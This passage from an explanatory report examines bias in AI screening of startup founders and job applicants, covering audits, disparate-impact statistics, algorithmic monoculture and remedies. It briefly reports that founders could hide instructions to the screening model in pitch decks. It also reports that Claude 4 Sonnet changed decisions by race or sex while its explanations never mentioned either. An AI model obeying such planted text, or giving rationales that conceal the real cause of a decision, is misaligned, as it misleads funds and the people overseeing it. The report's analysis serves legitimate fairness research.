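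Studies also disagree because they use different cues. Keita and colleagues changed several together: the name and title, the pronouns, a line about memberships, and adjectives such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they explained between a third and three-fifths of the salary gap, and the adjectives explained the rest. A pitch deck that describes its founder with such adjectives would still carry a gender cue after the name was removed.

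Simple tests also tend to understate bias. The models in Lukk's study mostly split the money equally when the appeals differed only in the claimants' names, but the bias was several times larger when the comparison was disguised. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025), GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed almost no racial gap when they assessed résumés with a bare prompt. When the prompt included a company's name, its location and text about its culture from its careers page, all three models chose Black candidates 6 to 9 percentage points more often than otherwise identical white candidates.

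Gao and colleagues attribute the change since 2023 to alignment training, which may have overcorrected for the bias in older text. OpenAI's models fit this explanation. GPT-3.5 favoured white names by 2.12 points, GPT-4o-mini favoured Black names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap. But the explanation rests on one model from 2023, and the audit did not vary the training itself. Results also date quickly, and Sapphire's DealsFlow system runs on GPT-6 Luna, which is newer than any model in these résumé audits.

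### The pull of famous institutions

Models respond to the names of institutions as well as people, and the direction of the effect is more consistent for institutions. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache, 2026) had four models score otherwise identical candidates for jobs, scholarships, grants and business loans from 0 to 10. Candidates from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) scored 0.30 points higher than those from the University of Guayaquil in Ecuador, and all four models favored MIT. Changing the candidate's name from John Smith to Juan Carlos Rodriguez or Omar Al-Hassan made no significant difference.

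Because MIT is also in a richer country, the researchers added a prestigious Mexican university and a little-known American one to separate the effects of prestige and country. Prestige raised scores by 0.19 points and country by 0.13. In the loan cases, which are the closest to investing, the effects were 0.28 and 0.26. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache conclude that alignment training has removed measurable discrimination by name but not by prestige. The claim about names is too strong, because they tested only three, all male, and a gap as large as the one in the Japanese audit would have fallen within their margin of error.

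*Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a much larger audit, reached a similar result. It had GPT-4o-mini review ten scientific papers under invented authors and collected 402,500 responses. It compared universities in the same state, pairing Harvard with Bridgewater State University and Stanford with California State University, Stanislaus. In every field, the same paper received a lower quality score when its author came from the less prestigious university. The effect on recommendations to reject was smaller and mostly vanished after correction for multiple tests. Howell and colleagues suggest that developers have trained models to avoid bias by race and sex but not by status, which is plausible but untested.

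Earlier evidence hints at where the preference comes from. In *Evaluation of LLMs Biases Towards Elite Universities*, Ranjan and Gupta (2024) asked three models to invent employees of Google, Meta and Microsoft. Four elite universities appeared at a rate of 72%, against 9% in LinkedIn data. The 72% is inflated because it counts every degree, so one invented person could count twice, which is how ChatGPT's rate reached 117%. But even Gemini, the least biased model, reached 28%. Company names may have a similar effect. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) found across 1.9 billion data points that models favour Western companies and wealthier countries.

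A swap audit measures how much weight a model gives to a school, but judging whether that weight is too high requires data on outcomes. A school can also signal race. When Karvonen and Marks added a line about an alumni network to anonymous résumés, models favoured candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. A school's name can therefore raise a founder's score for one reason and lower it for another.

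### Audits with startup pitches

There are few swap audits of startups. The main one, *Bias In, Symbolic Compliance Out?*, was presented at a conference in August 2026. It had GPT evaluate identical startup pitches 26,000 times, changing only the founder's name. GPT did not systematically give lower scores to founders from underrepresented minorities. It avoided ranking them last but did not make them more likely to win. At a fund that reads only the top few pitches, a founder gains nothing by moving from last place to the middle.

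The researchers then gave GPT the pitch along with comments simulating a biased human evaluator. *Bias In, Symbolic Compliance Out?* reports that GPT corrected open bias about identity more readily than the same bias presented as neutral criticism of the business, but that its corrections were small even when the bias was open. This matters for funds that ask a model for a second opinion on a partner's notes, since partners rarely write down that they doubt a founder because of her sex.

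In an experiment described by CUHK Business School, researchers had ChatGPT read texts about masculine or feminine traits and then judge a business proposal. They found little sign of gender stereotyping. But the founder's gender was not stated, so the experiment did not test whether a woman's name would change the judgement.

The audit method used in hiring and peer review also works for founder screening. The models' preference for prestige probably carries over too, since it appears across job, loan and research cases. The size and direction of name effects do not carry over, because they change with the model and the prompt. A fund would have to audit its own prompt, using real decks and its real cut-off, and repeat the audit whenever it changes any of these.

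### Trust in founders' claims

Founders write pitch decks to promote their companies, and language models can be bad at allowing for that. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o short descriptions of 50 startups, ten of which had succeeded, along with facts about their founders. The model approved all ten successes, but it approved 47 of the 50 startups overall, a precision of 21%. Screening this way would save an analyst almost no work.

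The full system adds web research, a model trained on past startups and a warning that many startups "present themselves with good words". Its best version approved nine of the ten startups that succeeded and 24 of the 40 that failed. It was therefore right half the time, while rejecting every startup would have been right 80% of the time.

Wang and colleagues think the models trust founders' claims too much, but they did not test this by removing the claims. Their sample of fifty startups is also very small. The same GPT-4o approved only about 5% of founders when given the anonymised career profiles of VCBench, so over-prediction depends on the material and the prompt as well as the model.

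Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* that developers train models to produce fluent text and reward confident answers over admissions of doubt. They also write that models tend to make neutral or negative passages sound more positive when summarising a document. If a fund has one model summarise a deck and another score the summary, a warning in the deck may not reach the second model.

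Language models may put honest founders at a disadvantage. Howell and colleagues cite research in which AI reviewers gave lower scores to scientific papers that disclosed their limitations, and a founder who admits to a weak quarter could be marked down in the same way. Checking claims against outside sources, as DealsFlow does, reduces the advantage of boasting, though it also lowered Duarte's score.

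### Pitches written by machine

Founders now write pitches with the same tools that funds use to read them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), researchers working with a leading European startup accelerator had a language model write its own versions of entrepreneurs' business plans. The study's 250 evaluators were at least as interested in these versions as in the originals. The model's scores for business plans also correlated with those of experienced investors.

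*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) finds that language models screening résumés can favour those they wrote over equivalent ones written by people or other models. If this extends to pitches, a founder could gain by guessing which model a fund uses and having it rewrite the deck. Two founders with the same business would then get different scores because they pay for different software. A fund can test for this with a swap audit, which keeps the facts of a deck the same and changes only who or what wrote it.

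Human investors are less receptive to AI-written pitches. Stanislavova (2026), in *AI Pitch Decks*, describes venture capitalists facing a "sea of sameness" as founders turn to AI for their decks. Robbins (2026), in *VCs backed the AI boom. Now founders are burying them in slop*, reports that investors now screen founders on how they use AI in emails and decks. A founder may therefore need a deck that a model rates highly at the first step and that doesn't look machine-made to the partner at the second. Founders who write in a second language are probably the most exposed, because they gain most from AI drafting and may find it hardest to disguise.

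*Ghost Framing Theory* (2026) predicts that the exchange between founders and investors will speed up, with founders using AI to tailor pitches to each investor and investors using it to monitor founders and check their own biases. The paper offers theory and examples but no measurements. Some founders could also hide instructions to the model in a pitch deck's text. Howell and colleagues note that researchers have already documented such attacks on AI systems that review scientific papers.

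### Fairness instructions, hidden names and edited models

The easiest remedy is to tell the model in the prompt to ignore race and sex. Karvonen and Marks tried four such instructions, from a brief legal reminder to a detailed statement of fairness principles, and in simple tests the gaps fell to almost nothing. But when the prompts included realistic company details, gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared despite these instructions. In one open model, Mistral Small, the gap grew from 2 to 11 points.

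Other changes to the prompt had unpredictable effects. Asking for reasoning before the answer removed the racial gap in the three commercial models. The gap came back when the researchers also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates, and venture funds are at least that selective. The bias consistently favoured Black and female candidates, even after the researchers deleted the passages about diversity from the company's description.

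Karvonen and Marks found 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's race or sex changed. None of its explanations mentioned either one. A partner who reads a model's rationale for rejecting a founder may likewise see a reasonable explanation that differs from the actual cause.

Other audits also found that instructions do little to reduce bias. In the Japanese study, telling models to disregard the candidate's name and gender made no meaningful difference overall, though the preference for women shrank somewhat in GPT-4o and grew in Llama 3.3. Gerszberg and colleagues found that neither including a diversity statement nor asking for reasons reduced bias consistently, and asking for reasons made models up to 40% less likely to hire anyone.

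Hiding the name worked much better. When Hoffstedde and colleagues replaced each name with a neutral marker, almost the whole preference for women disappeared. However, GPT-4o refused to answer 42% of the requests with hidden names, apparently because its safety filter reacted to the marker. Hiding names also leaves other clues in place, such as the college line that Karvonen and Marks added. A fund's software also needs the founder's name to search the web, so it would have to do the research first, remove the identifying details and only then ask a model for a score.

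Karvonen and Marks also tried changing the model itself. As a language model reads, it turns each word into a long list of numbers, called activations, and ideas such as sex or race often correspond to a direction among those numbers. The researchers found the direction by comparing the average activations for texts about, say, Black and white people. They then moved every activation to the midpoint between the two groups along that direction:

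v′ = v − (v·u − b) u

Here v is the original list of numbers, u is the direction, v·u is the position of v along u, and b is the midpoint. If Black names sit at 3 and white names at −1, the edit moves both to the midpoint, 1. The rest of v stays the same, so the model still processes the candidate's work history as before.

The edit cut the gaps in four open models to below 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually to below 1. It also worked on the résumés where only a college indicated race, although the researchers had found the direction using names. The edit lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model.

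An edit like this requires access to a model's internal numbers, so a fund can apply it to an open model it runs itself but not to GPT, Claude or Gemini over the internet. Karvonen and Marks tested only Black and white candidates and only men and women. They also did not try to remove the preference for prestigious institutions, and fairness instructions about race or sex do not address it either.

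## Measuring disparate impact in one firm and across many

A fund that hides names or rewrites its prompt still has to find out whether the change altered who gets through. To do that, it needs to know how many founders in each group the screening model assessed and how many passed.

### One fund's numbers

As before, a group's selection rate is the share of its founders who pass, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest rate of any group.

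The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024) generally regards an impact ratio below four-fifths (0.8) as evidence of adverse impact. This four-fifths rule comes from federal guidelines of 1978. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the agency now plans to rescind the guidelines, although the anti-discrimination statute stays in force. The guidelines are for employers, but a fund can use the same calculation.

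Suppose 800 men and 200 women apply to a fund in one year, and 44 men and 6 women advance. The selection rates are 5.5% and 3%, so the impact ratio is 0.55, far below the benchmark. But the ratio depends on very few people. If three more women had advanced in place of three men, it would have been 0.88.

A significance test estimates how easily chance alone could produce such a gap. The usual one here is the two-proportion z-test:

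z = (s₁ − s₂) / √( s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

In this formula s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, and s is the selection rate of everyone together. For the fund,

z = (0.055 − 0.030) / √( 0.05 × 0.95 × (1/800 + 1/200) ) = 0.025 / 0.0172 = 1.45

By convention, a gap is statistically significant if z is at least 1.96. A z that large would occur by chance only 5% of the time if the groups had equal prospects. The fund's z of 1.45 would be reached about 15% of the time, so the fund fails the four-fifths rule without having a significant gap. If 5,000 founders had applied and each group's rate had stayed the same, the ratio would still be 0.55 but z would be 3.2, which is very unlikely to be luck.

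DCI Consulting (2010) names Fisher's exact test as the other common method. It computes the probability directly, which suits small counts. If the fund had chosen its 50 founders at random, it would have chosen six or fewer women about one time in ten.

The four-fifths rule on its own is a poor guide for a fund of this size. If the fund picked 50 of its 1,000 applicants at random every year, one sex's selection rate would fall below four-fifths of the other's in more than half the years. If it picked 250 of 5,000, that would happen in about 15% of years.

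Strict cut-offs make the problem worse, because statistical significance depends mostly on how many people pass. A lenient screen that passed 55% of the 800 men and 30% of the 200 women would have the same impact ratio of 0.55, but z would be 6.3. At a venture fund that passes 5% of founders, a ratio of 0.55 becomes significant only with roughly 1,800 applicants.

In very large samples, the two tests can disagree the other way. If a fund scores 50,000 leads a year, four-fifths of them men, and passes 5.5% of the men and 5% of the women, its impact ratio is 0.91, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. But z is 1.98, so the gap is just statistically significant. Under the EEOC's guidelines, a smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms. Here the practical difference is that 50 more of the 10,000 women would pass at the men's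 rate.

When numbers are too small to be reliable, the guidelines suggest looking at a longer period, or at results from others who used the same procedure in the same way. Courts also discount small samples. Constangy's *woefully thin statistics doom adverse impact claim* describes a judge who rejected a man's claim that a promotion process disadvantaged men, partly because the sample was too small. A fund with 1,000 applicants a year would need almost two years of records to reach significance at a ratio of 0.55, and it may change its prompt or model several times in that period. Pooling results with other funds that use the same software would be quicker, but it can hide the gaps the fund is looking for, as the hiring data below show.

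The fund must also decide which stage to measure. Under the guidelines, the agencies normally look first at the whole selection process and examine its parts only if the whole shows adverse impact. That order doesn't suit a fund that closes four deals a year, because only its first round of screening covers enough founders to test.

Selection rates also depend on who is counted in the pool, which a fund can enlarge at will by scraping the web. Suppose the fund in the example adds 200 women from a public directory, and two of them advance. The women's selection rate falls from 3% to 2% and the impact ratio from 0.55 to 0.36, even though two more women have advanced and the fund has treated nobody worse. The guidelines make an exception for special recruiting that makes a group's applicant pool atypical, so a fund should report scraped leads and real applicants separately.

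### Equal accuracy or equal errors

The impact ratio takes no account of who would have succeeded. Two other standards do, and a fund generally cannot meet both.

The first standard is that scores should be equally accurate for every group. Of the founders the model gives a 13% chance of success, 13% of the men and 13% of the women should succeed. Statisticians call such scores calibrated. The second standard is that error rates should be equal, so that strong men and strong women are equally likely to be turned away, and weak men and weak women are equally likely to get through.

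The conflict follows from a little algebra. Let p be a group's base rate, a the average score of its founders who go on to succeed, and b the average score of those who fail. Calibrated scores must average out to the base rate, so

p × a + (1 − p) × b = p

which rearranges to

b / (1 − a) = p / (1 − p)

If the error rates were equal at every cut-off, a and b would be the same for men and women, and so would the left-hand side. But the right-hand side is 0.11 for a group with a base rate of 10% and 0.05 for a group with a base rate of 5%. So both standards can hold only if the base rates are equal or the model predicts perfectly.

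A hypothetical example shows how the choice affects founders. Suppose a fund is screening 1,000 men, of whom 100 would succeed, and 1,000 women, of whom 50 would. This gap is close to the one in Lyonnet and Stern's French data, where men were nearly twice as likely as women to reach the top 1% by revenue. Suppose also that the evidence in founders' files separates successes from failures equally well for both sexes, with an AUC of 0.71, the figure DealsFlow reached for write-offs, and that the strength of the evidence follows a bell curve. The fund can read about 300 files.

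| | One cut-off on a calibrated score | Equal error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Men who pass | 250 | 154 |
| Women who pass | 47 | 143 |
| Impact ratio | 0.19 | 0.93 |
| Successful men found | 50 of 100 | 36 of 100 |
| Successful women found | 8 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
| Unsuccessful men who pass | 22% | 13% |
| Unsuccessful women who pass | 4% | 13% |
| Precision, men and women | 20% and 17% | 23% and 13% |

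In the first column, the fund reads everyone with at least a 13% chance of success. It finds 58 successes, the most it can get from 297 readings, but it misses 84% of the women who would have succeeded. A woman needs much stronger evidence than a man to reach 13%, because women have a lower base rate of success. To calculate her score, the model has to use her sex or proxies for it, such as past employers.

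In the second column, the fund holds men and women to the same standard of evidence. It finds 54 successes, four fewer than in the first column, but more than twice as many of the successful women. However, the women it reviews succeed about half as often as the men. Partners who notice this may become warier of women, much as the investors studied by Hebert and colleagues gave women less money after another woman's company had failed. Because most founders of either sex fail, equal selection rates would give almost the same result here as equal error rates.

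A calibrated score with one cut-off therefore favours the fund's hit rate and the group with the higher base rate, while equal error rates favour strong founders from the other group. The loss of four successes in this example would change with the accuracy of the evidence and the gap in base rates.

The base rates depend on the success label. If success means raising another round, a calibrated score will reproduce any preference investors have for men. If it means an exit, the former co-founders whom Hebert and colleagues studied would have nearly equal base rates, and a fund screening founders like them could come close to meeting both standards.

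### Four million job applications

The largest test of these measures on a working system comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studies pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants for other firms. Pymetrics gave the researchers the records of 4,197,168 applications from December 2018 to December 2022. About 3.4 million people had applied to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, many with revenues above $5 billion.

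Applicants to these employers play 12 or 16 short online games, which measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed, trust and planning. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 people who already do the job from random profiles in its database. The model scores each applicant from 0 to 1. About 58% score 0.5 or above and get a "recommend", and employers rarely look at the rest. The games contain no names, schools or past employers, and pymetrics aims to remove bias from each model before a client uses it.

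Across all applications, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. These results look fair, since the lowest impact ratio is 0.90, well above the four-fifths threshold. In its own research, pymetrics had reported similar results.

Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, since US guidelines judge discrimination job by job. They counted a position as showing adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. Testing hundreds of positions produces some false alarms, so they applied a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged positions to 5%.

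| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with enough data to test | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 82 (10.62%) | 47 (5.32%) |
| The same without the correction | 136 (17.6%) | 75 (8.5%) |
| Share of the group's applications sent to those positions | 25.87% | 14.74% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.70% | 18.53% |
| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the most-selected one | 11,513 | 29,320 |

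The rates by application and by applicant are easy to mix up. In the paper, 26% is the share of applications, but Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, says that 26% of Black applicants applied to such positions.

The gap was wider for some combinations of race and sex. Black women sent 44% of their applications to positions where their selection rate was markedly lower than that of the most-selected combination. Adverse impact by sex alone was rare, affecting women in 1.75% of positions and men in 0.10%.

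Pooling results across firms hides these gaps because a group can do badly at one firm and well at another. Suppose a vendor sells the same founder score to two funds, each of which screens 100 men and 100 women. The first passes 30 men and 10 women, and the second passes 10 men and 30 women. Together they pass 40 of each, so the ratio of the lower pass rate to the higher is 1, though it is 0.33 at each fund alone. A fund can therefore learn very little about its own screen from an audit that pools all of the vendor's customers. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told HR Dive that she had expected pymetrics to be "an example of best practice" because it had published audits. Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'*.

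About 62% of the applicants did not report belonging to one of the four racial groups in the study, and more than half the positions had too little data for a test on Black applicants. Bommasani and colleagues think they undercounted the problem, because they could not flag positions they could not test. They probably did undercount the number of affected positions, but the percentages could be too high or too low, because people who state their race may differ from those who don't.

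The study also had no measure of how well applicants would have done in the jobs, so it cannot show whether the models chose well or whether an equally good model with smaller gaps was available. In the United States, a high rate of adverse impact is enough to start an investigation but does not prove that an employer broke the law. Bana recommends that employers let a random subset of applicants through the first stage and see how they fare. Tang and Carson similarly advise funds to review a sample of automatic rejections.

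The finding on pooling also applies to founder scores because it is a matter of arithmetic. The percentages do not carry over, since Pymetrics measures gameplay, while founder scores are based on careers, schools and pitch decks, which reveal far more about a person's background.

### Rejected by every employer

When people apply to several employers that use pymetrics, the company usually scores the same performance each time, because it stores their game results and reuses them for 330 days. Some employers also use the same model. Bommasani and colleagues found 42 models in use at more than one employer, so an applicant who failed one of these models at the first employer was certain to fail it at the second.

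Systemic rejection means being rejected from every position one applies to. It happened to 10% of people who applied to four positions and 4% of those who applied to ten, though the second group had only 522 people, about 21 of whom were rejected everywhere.

Some people would be rejected everywhere by chance alone, so the researchers calculated a baseline. They imagined four random people applying to one position each, instead of one person applying to all four, and asked how often all four would be rejected. If every position rejected the average 41.8% of applicants, this would happen 0.418⁴, or about 3%, of the time. For ten positions, it would happen about 0.02% of the time. The study's baseline is more complicated because rejection rates differ between positions, but the observed rate of rejection everywhere was significantly higher than that baseline for every number of applications.

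Decisions could also be correlated because some applicants are weaker and any sensible employer would reject them. To test this, Bommasani and colleagues used data from an experiment in which Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 invented résumés to 108 large US companies. In that data, the rate of complete failure closely matched the baseline. Among invented applicants with ten applications, 3.2% heard from nobody, compared with the 6.4% expected if decisions were independent. The researchers take this to suggest that the excess at pymetrics comes from its central position.

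The comparison is limited because Kline and colleagues designed their résumés to be equally appealing, so their invented applicants did not differ in quality the way real people do. When no applicant is better than another, independent employers have no differences in quality to agree on, and the results will match the baseline. If 108 separate human recruiters had judged real applicants, they might also have rejected the same people more often than chance predicts. The pymetrics data show that its decisions are correlated, but not how much of the correlation comes from the shared vendor and how much from real differences in ability.

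Because a model gives the same answer to the same input, the researchers could also test what would happen if each person had applied everywhere. They asked pymetrics to run a random sample of applicants through 495 models. Of the 939 people with usable results, none failed every model, and the least successful was recommended by 52.

Nobody applies to 495 jobs, so the researchers also looked at a narrower set for each person, averaging 145 models, that had assessed people who applied to the same positions as that person. When models were drawn at random from these sets, an applicant would need 25 applications to bring the chance of failing all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. In the data, 84% of people applied through pymetrics only once.

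A recommendation from pymetrics only puts an applicant in front of a recruiter, so getting an interview takes more applications than getting a recommendation. The simulation is still fairly reassuring for people who can apply widely, but it is bad news for those who can't, such as applicants tied to one town or one trade.

### Is monoculture harmful?

The pymetrics study tests a theory about algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. According to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), monoculture arises partly because few organisations have the means to build their own systems. More than 60% of the Fortune 100 use the same hiring vendor, HireVue. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposes that the more components different systems share, such as training data or an underlying model, the more people they will all reject. Critics consider this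 unfair to those people even if each decision is accurate on average.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that several of the objections to firms sharing an algorithm fail. Their main reply is that sharing one doesn't change the number of jobs. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people end up without a job either way. When the firms do share an algorithm, the first firm's hire leaves the pool, and the candidate ranked next is then first in line at the second firm.

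They illustrate this with three candidates and two firms. If both firms use one ranking, there are six possible orders, and a given candidate comes last and gets no job in two of them. If each firm has its own ranking, there are 36 possible pairs of orders, and the same candidate gets no job in 12. The chance is one-third either way. A shared algorithm with an extreme prejudice against one group would shut out the whole group, but separate algorithms can also leave a group with nothing, since a candidate who comes second on every list may never get an offer.

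This reply doesn't conflict with the pymetrics findings, which count failures at the screening stage, not people who end up unemployed. Hedden and Raghavan consider a pass at the first stage worth little unless it changes who gets the job. They also point out that bias is easier to find in one algorithm than in many. For example, the pymetrics researchers could examine 156 employers only because one company held the records.

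They are also unconvinced by worries about effort and manipulation. A single algorithm gives everyone one target to game, but an applicant facing many algorithms can pick one to game. Separate algorithms also reward people who send more applications, who tend to be richer.

Hedden and Raghavan find two objections about information more persuasive. One is that separate judgements together contain more knowledge than a single judgement. In a model by Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan, two firms can each use their own algorithm or a slightly more accurate shared one. Each firm does better with the shared algorithm, whatever the other does, but if both use it, they can end up with weaker hires on average than if each had used its own. This is because firms that judge independently, even with slightly less accurate algorithms, can catch mistakes that they would both make with a shared one.

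The other objection is that a shared system may never learn about people it undervalues. If every firm relies on the same record of past results, a type of candidate with a few early failures may never get another try. Hedden and Raghavan simulated firms that hired from 100 candidates over 200 rounds and learned from the results. Firms with separate starting information did better than firms that shared limited information.

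Their answer to both objections is to combine the separate algorithms into one, for example by averaging their scores. In their simulations, the combined algorithm chose better candidates than the separate ones, which chose better candidates than an ordinary shared one. They conclude that monoculture is "less problematic than its critics have supposed" but concede that combining many firms' judgements may not be feasible. Their models are also simplified, assuming that firms hire entirely by algorithm and that the separate algorithms make independent errors, which real algorithms don't.

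### Investors who buy the same data

Venture funds meet some of the conditions for a monoculture. The firms in the Oxford interviews use much the same signals, many smaller ones subscribe to the same few databases, and funds that use language models choose from a handful of developers. In *When The First Reader Is A Machine*, Ellis-Taitt (2026) worries more that AI models screening biotechnology startups for investors will all assess a company the same way than that they will misjudge it, but does not measure how similar their assessments are.

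Ines Duarte, the hypothetical founder, lost points because her deck and online profile gave different job titles. Every other fund that collects both documents may also lower her score, and since she hasn't applied to them, she has no reason to correct the profile.

Hedden and Raghavan's argument about fixed numbers is weaker for startups than for jobs. A worker usually takes one job, but a startup can take money from several funds at once and in later rounds. If every fund gives the same company the top score, they can all invest in it and leave less money for other startups. Hedden and Raghavan accept that monoculture would exclude more people where one winner can collect every prize, as with film awards. Venture deals fall between awards and jobs, because each round limits how much a startup raises and founders choose whose money to take.

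Competition should limit the herding. Hedden and Raghavan give the example of drug companies that all use the same algorithm to find promising compounds. Only one company can patent a given compound, so the others have reason to look elsewhere. Similarly, when ten funds compete to invest in one startup, its price rises, and a fund can earn more by backing a good founder whom the others' software has missed.

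A seed fund, unlike an employer, has a reason to agree with other firms, because it needs later investors to fund its startups. A score trained on later funding rounds builds that agreement into the initial screening.

The most serious harm to investors would be missing good companies. Suppose 1,000 founders are looking for money, 20 of whom would succeed, and 20 funds can each read 50 files. Each fund uses a screen with the same AUC of 0.71 as before. If they all buy the same score and use the same cut-off, they all read the same 50 files, which contain about four of the 20 successes, and no partner sees the rest. If the screens made independent errors, each fund would still find about four successes, but together the funds would read about 640 founders' files, including those of nearly all 20 successes.

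Both cases are extremes. Investors' errors were not independent even before they used a common score, because they already shared contacts, schools and an idea of what a winner looks like. Crumling's results on data-driven firms suggest that a common score might even widen the market if it reached founders whom none of the partners would have met. Whether the software makes funds more alike depends on which selection methods it replaces.

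As a rough baseline, 24% of the startups that the Chicago fund rejected without scoring between 2015 and 2021 went on to raise at least $1 million, so a rejection did not rule out later funding. If that share fell at many funds as they adopted similar software, while total funding and applicant quality stayed the same, the drop would be a sign of growing monoculture.

The direct test would copy the pymetrics hiring study. A vendor that sells founder scores to many funds could count how often the same founder falls below every fund's cut-off and compare that with the rate expected if the funds decided independently. The vendor would also have to follow the rejected founders for several years. Otherwise, as in the hiring study, there would be no way to tell whether the funds were all wrong or all right to reject a founder.

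## Ways to reduce disparity and what they cost

A fund that finds a gap between groups can change the inputs to its screening model, the outcome the model predicts, which version of the model it uses, or how many applications it reads that score below the cut-off. Most of these changes mean that the fund misses more successful founders or spends more hours reading.

### Hiding names, schools and employers

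In the Japanese résumé audit, hiding names removed almost all of the language models' preference for women. Hiding traits from a model trained on past outcomes can instead lower the share of Black and Hispanic applicants it picks. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) built résumé-screening models from the records of a Fortune 500 company, including one that adds points for applicants who differ from those the company already knows. When that model's inputs included race, ethnicity and sex, 24% of its picks were Black or Hispanic. Without those inputs, the share fell to 14%, still above the recruiters' 9%.

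The white share of picks also fell, from 33% to 23%, while the Asian share rose from 43% to 63%. Asian applicants made up 58% of the pool, so the original model did not treat being Asian as unusual. The blinded model used only their schooling and work histories, which were less common, and gave them more points. The blinded model's picks were slightly weaker overall.

Schools and employers are harder to hide because they are related to success as well as to group membership. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors about how US lenders handle such inputs. Many lenders sort inputs into red, yellow and green lists. Red inputs stay out of models, yellow ones need further analysis, and green ones have a clear link to credit. A fund could put a school's rank on the yellow list and keep it only if it improves predictions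 within each group.

Deleting an input can also hurt the founders it was meant to help if people then make the decision. Cowgill (2020) points out in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* that an algorithm can deduct points from inexperienced applicants and still help them, if human screeners would have deducted more. French investors gave elite schools about three times the weight they deserved, so a score that includes the school at its proper weight may serve founders from other schools better than a partner's judgement.

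### Changing the success label

Some hiring vendors train their models to predict whether a recruiter will interview an applicant. Others predict hiring but count everyone the recruiter turned away as a failure. Both labels mix up the recruiter's decision with the applicant's quality, so Li and colleagues avoided them and trained only on applicants the company had interviewed. A fund that labels every founder it rejected a failure makes the same mistake as these vendors.

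A better training label does not guarantee less disparity. When the researchers switched from predicting who would join the company to predicting who would get an offer, the share of Black and Hispanic candidates among the standard model's picks fell from about 4% to under 2%.

The case for changing the label is stronger for founders. Among the former co-founders whom Hebert and colleagues followed, men and women differed more in later funding than in exits, so a model trained on exits should rate them more alike. But only about an eighth as many startups in Bissoto's records went public as raised another round, so a fund that switched its label to public listings would have far fewer successes to train on.

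### Searching for a less discriminatory model

In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) trace this remedy to US disparate impact law. The plaintiff shows that a practice produces a gap between groups, and the defendant argues that the practice serves a business need. The plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative, which is another practice that meets the need equally well with a smaller gap.

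Less discriminatory alternatives to an algorithm often exist because training involves chance, so two models trained on the same data can be equally accurate overall and still pick different people. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) concludes that such an alternative exists in nearly all cases and that firms should make reasonable efforts to find it.

In this invented example, a fund has test data on 1,000 men and 1,000 women, 150 of whom succeeded. It trains the same kind of model three times with different random settings, and each version picks 300 founders.

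| Version | Men picked | Women picked | Impact ratio | Successes found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 240 | 60 | 0.25 | 57 |
| B | 200 | 100 | 0.50 | 56 |
| C | 160 | 140 | 0.88 | 53 |

A fund willing to accept a 2% loss would replace A with B, which doubles the impact ratio but misses one more success. Choosing C would require accepting a 7% loss. US law is inconsistent on how large a loss a firm must accept to reduce disparity.

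Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, measured the trade-off between disparity and accuracy on public lending, employment and mortgage data. They paired each dataset with three standard methods and trained 5,000 models per pairing, 45 times over. The gap in selection rates often varied by about 20% between the best and worst models, while accuracy almost always varied by less than 5%. In most pairings, choosing the model with the smallest gap reduced accuracy very little. The main exception was one method on the mortgage data, where it reduced accuracy by about 5%. After about 60 models, each extra one narrowed the gap by only hundredths of a percent.

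Founder data could give different results. Each of these models used a sample of only 3,000 people, not far from the 4,500 public profiles in VCBench, and Hays and colleagues expect less variation with more data. But accuracy is a poor measure when successes are as rare as in VCBench, because two models with nearly equal accuracy could find very different numbers of successful founders. A fund should instead compare how many successful founders each model finds, as in the table.

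The improvement also has to hold for new applicants. Laufer and colleagues show how easily a rule can be made to look good on past data. If it selects exactly the applicants known to have succeeded in one dataset and everyone in another, it is perfectly accurate on the first and has no gap on the second. Searching through many versions of a model has a milder form of this problem, because the best version's result is partly due to luck. When Laufer and colleagues tested on held-out data, random retraining sometimes narrowed the gap without reducing performance.

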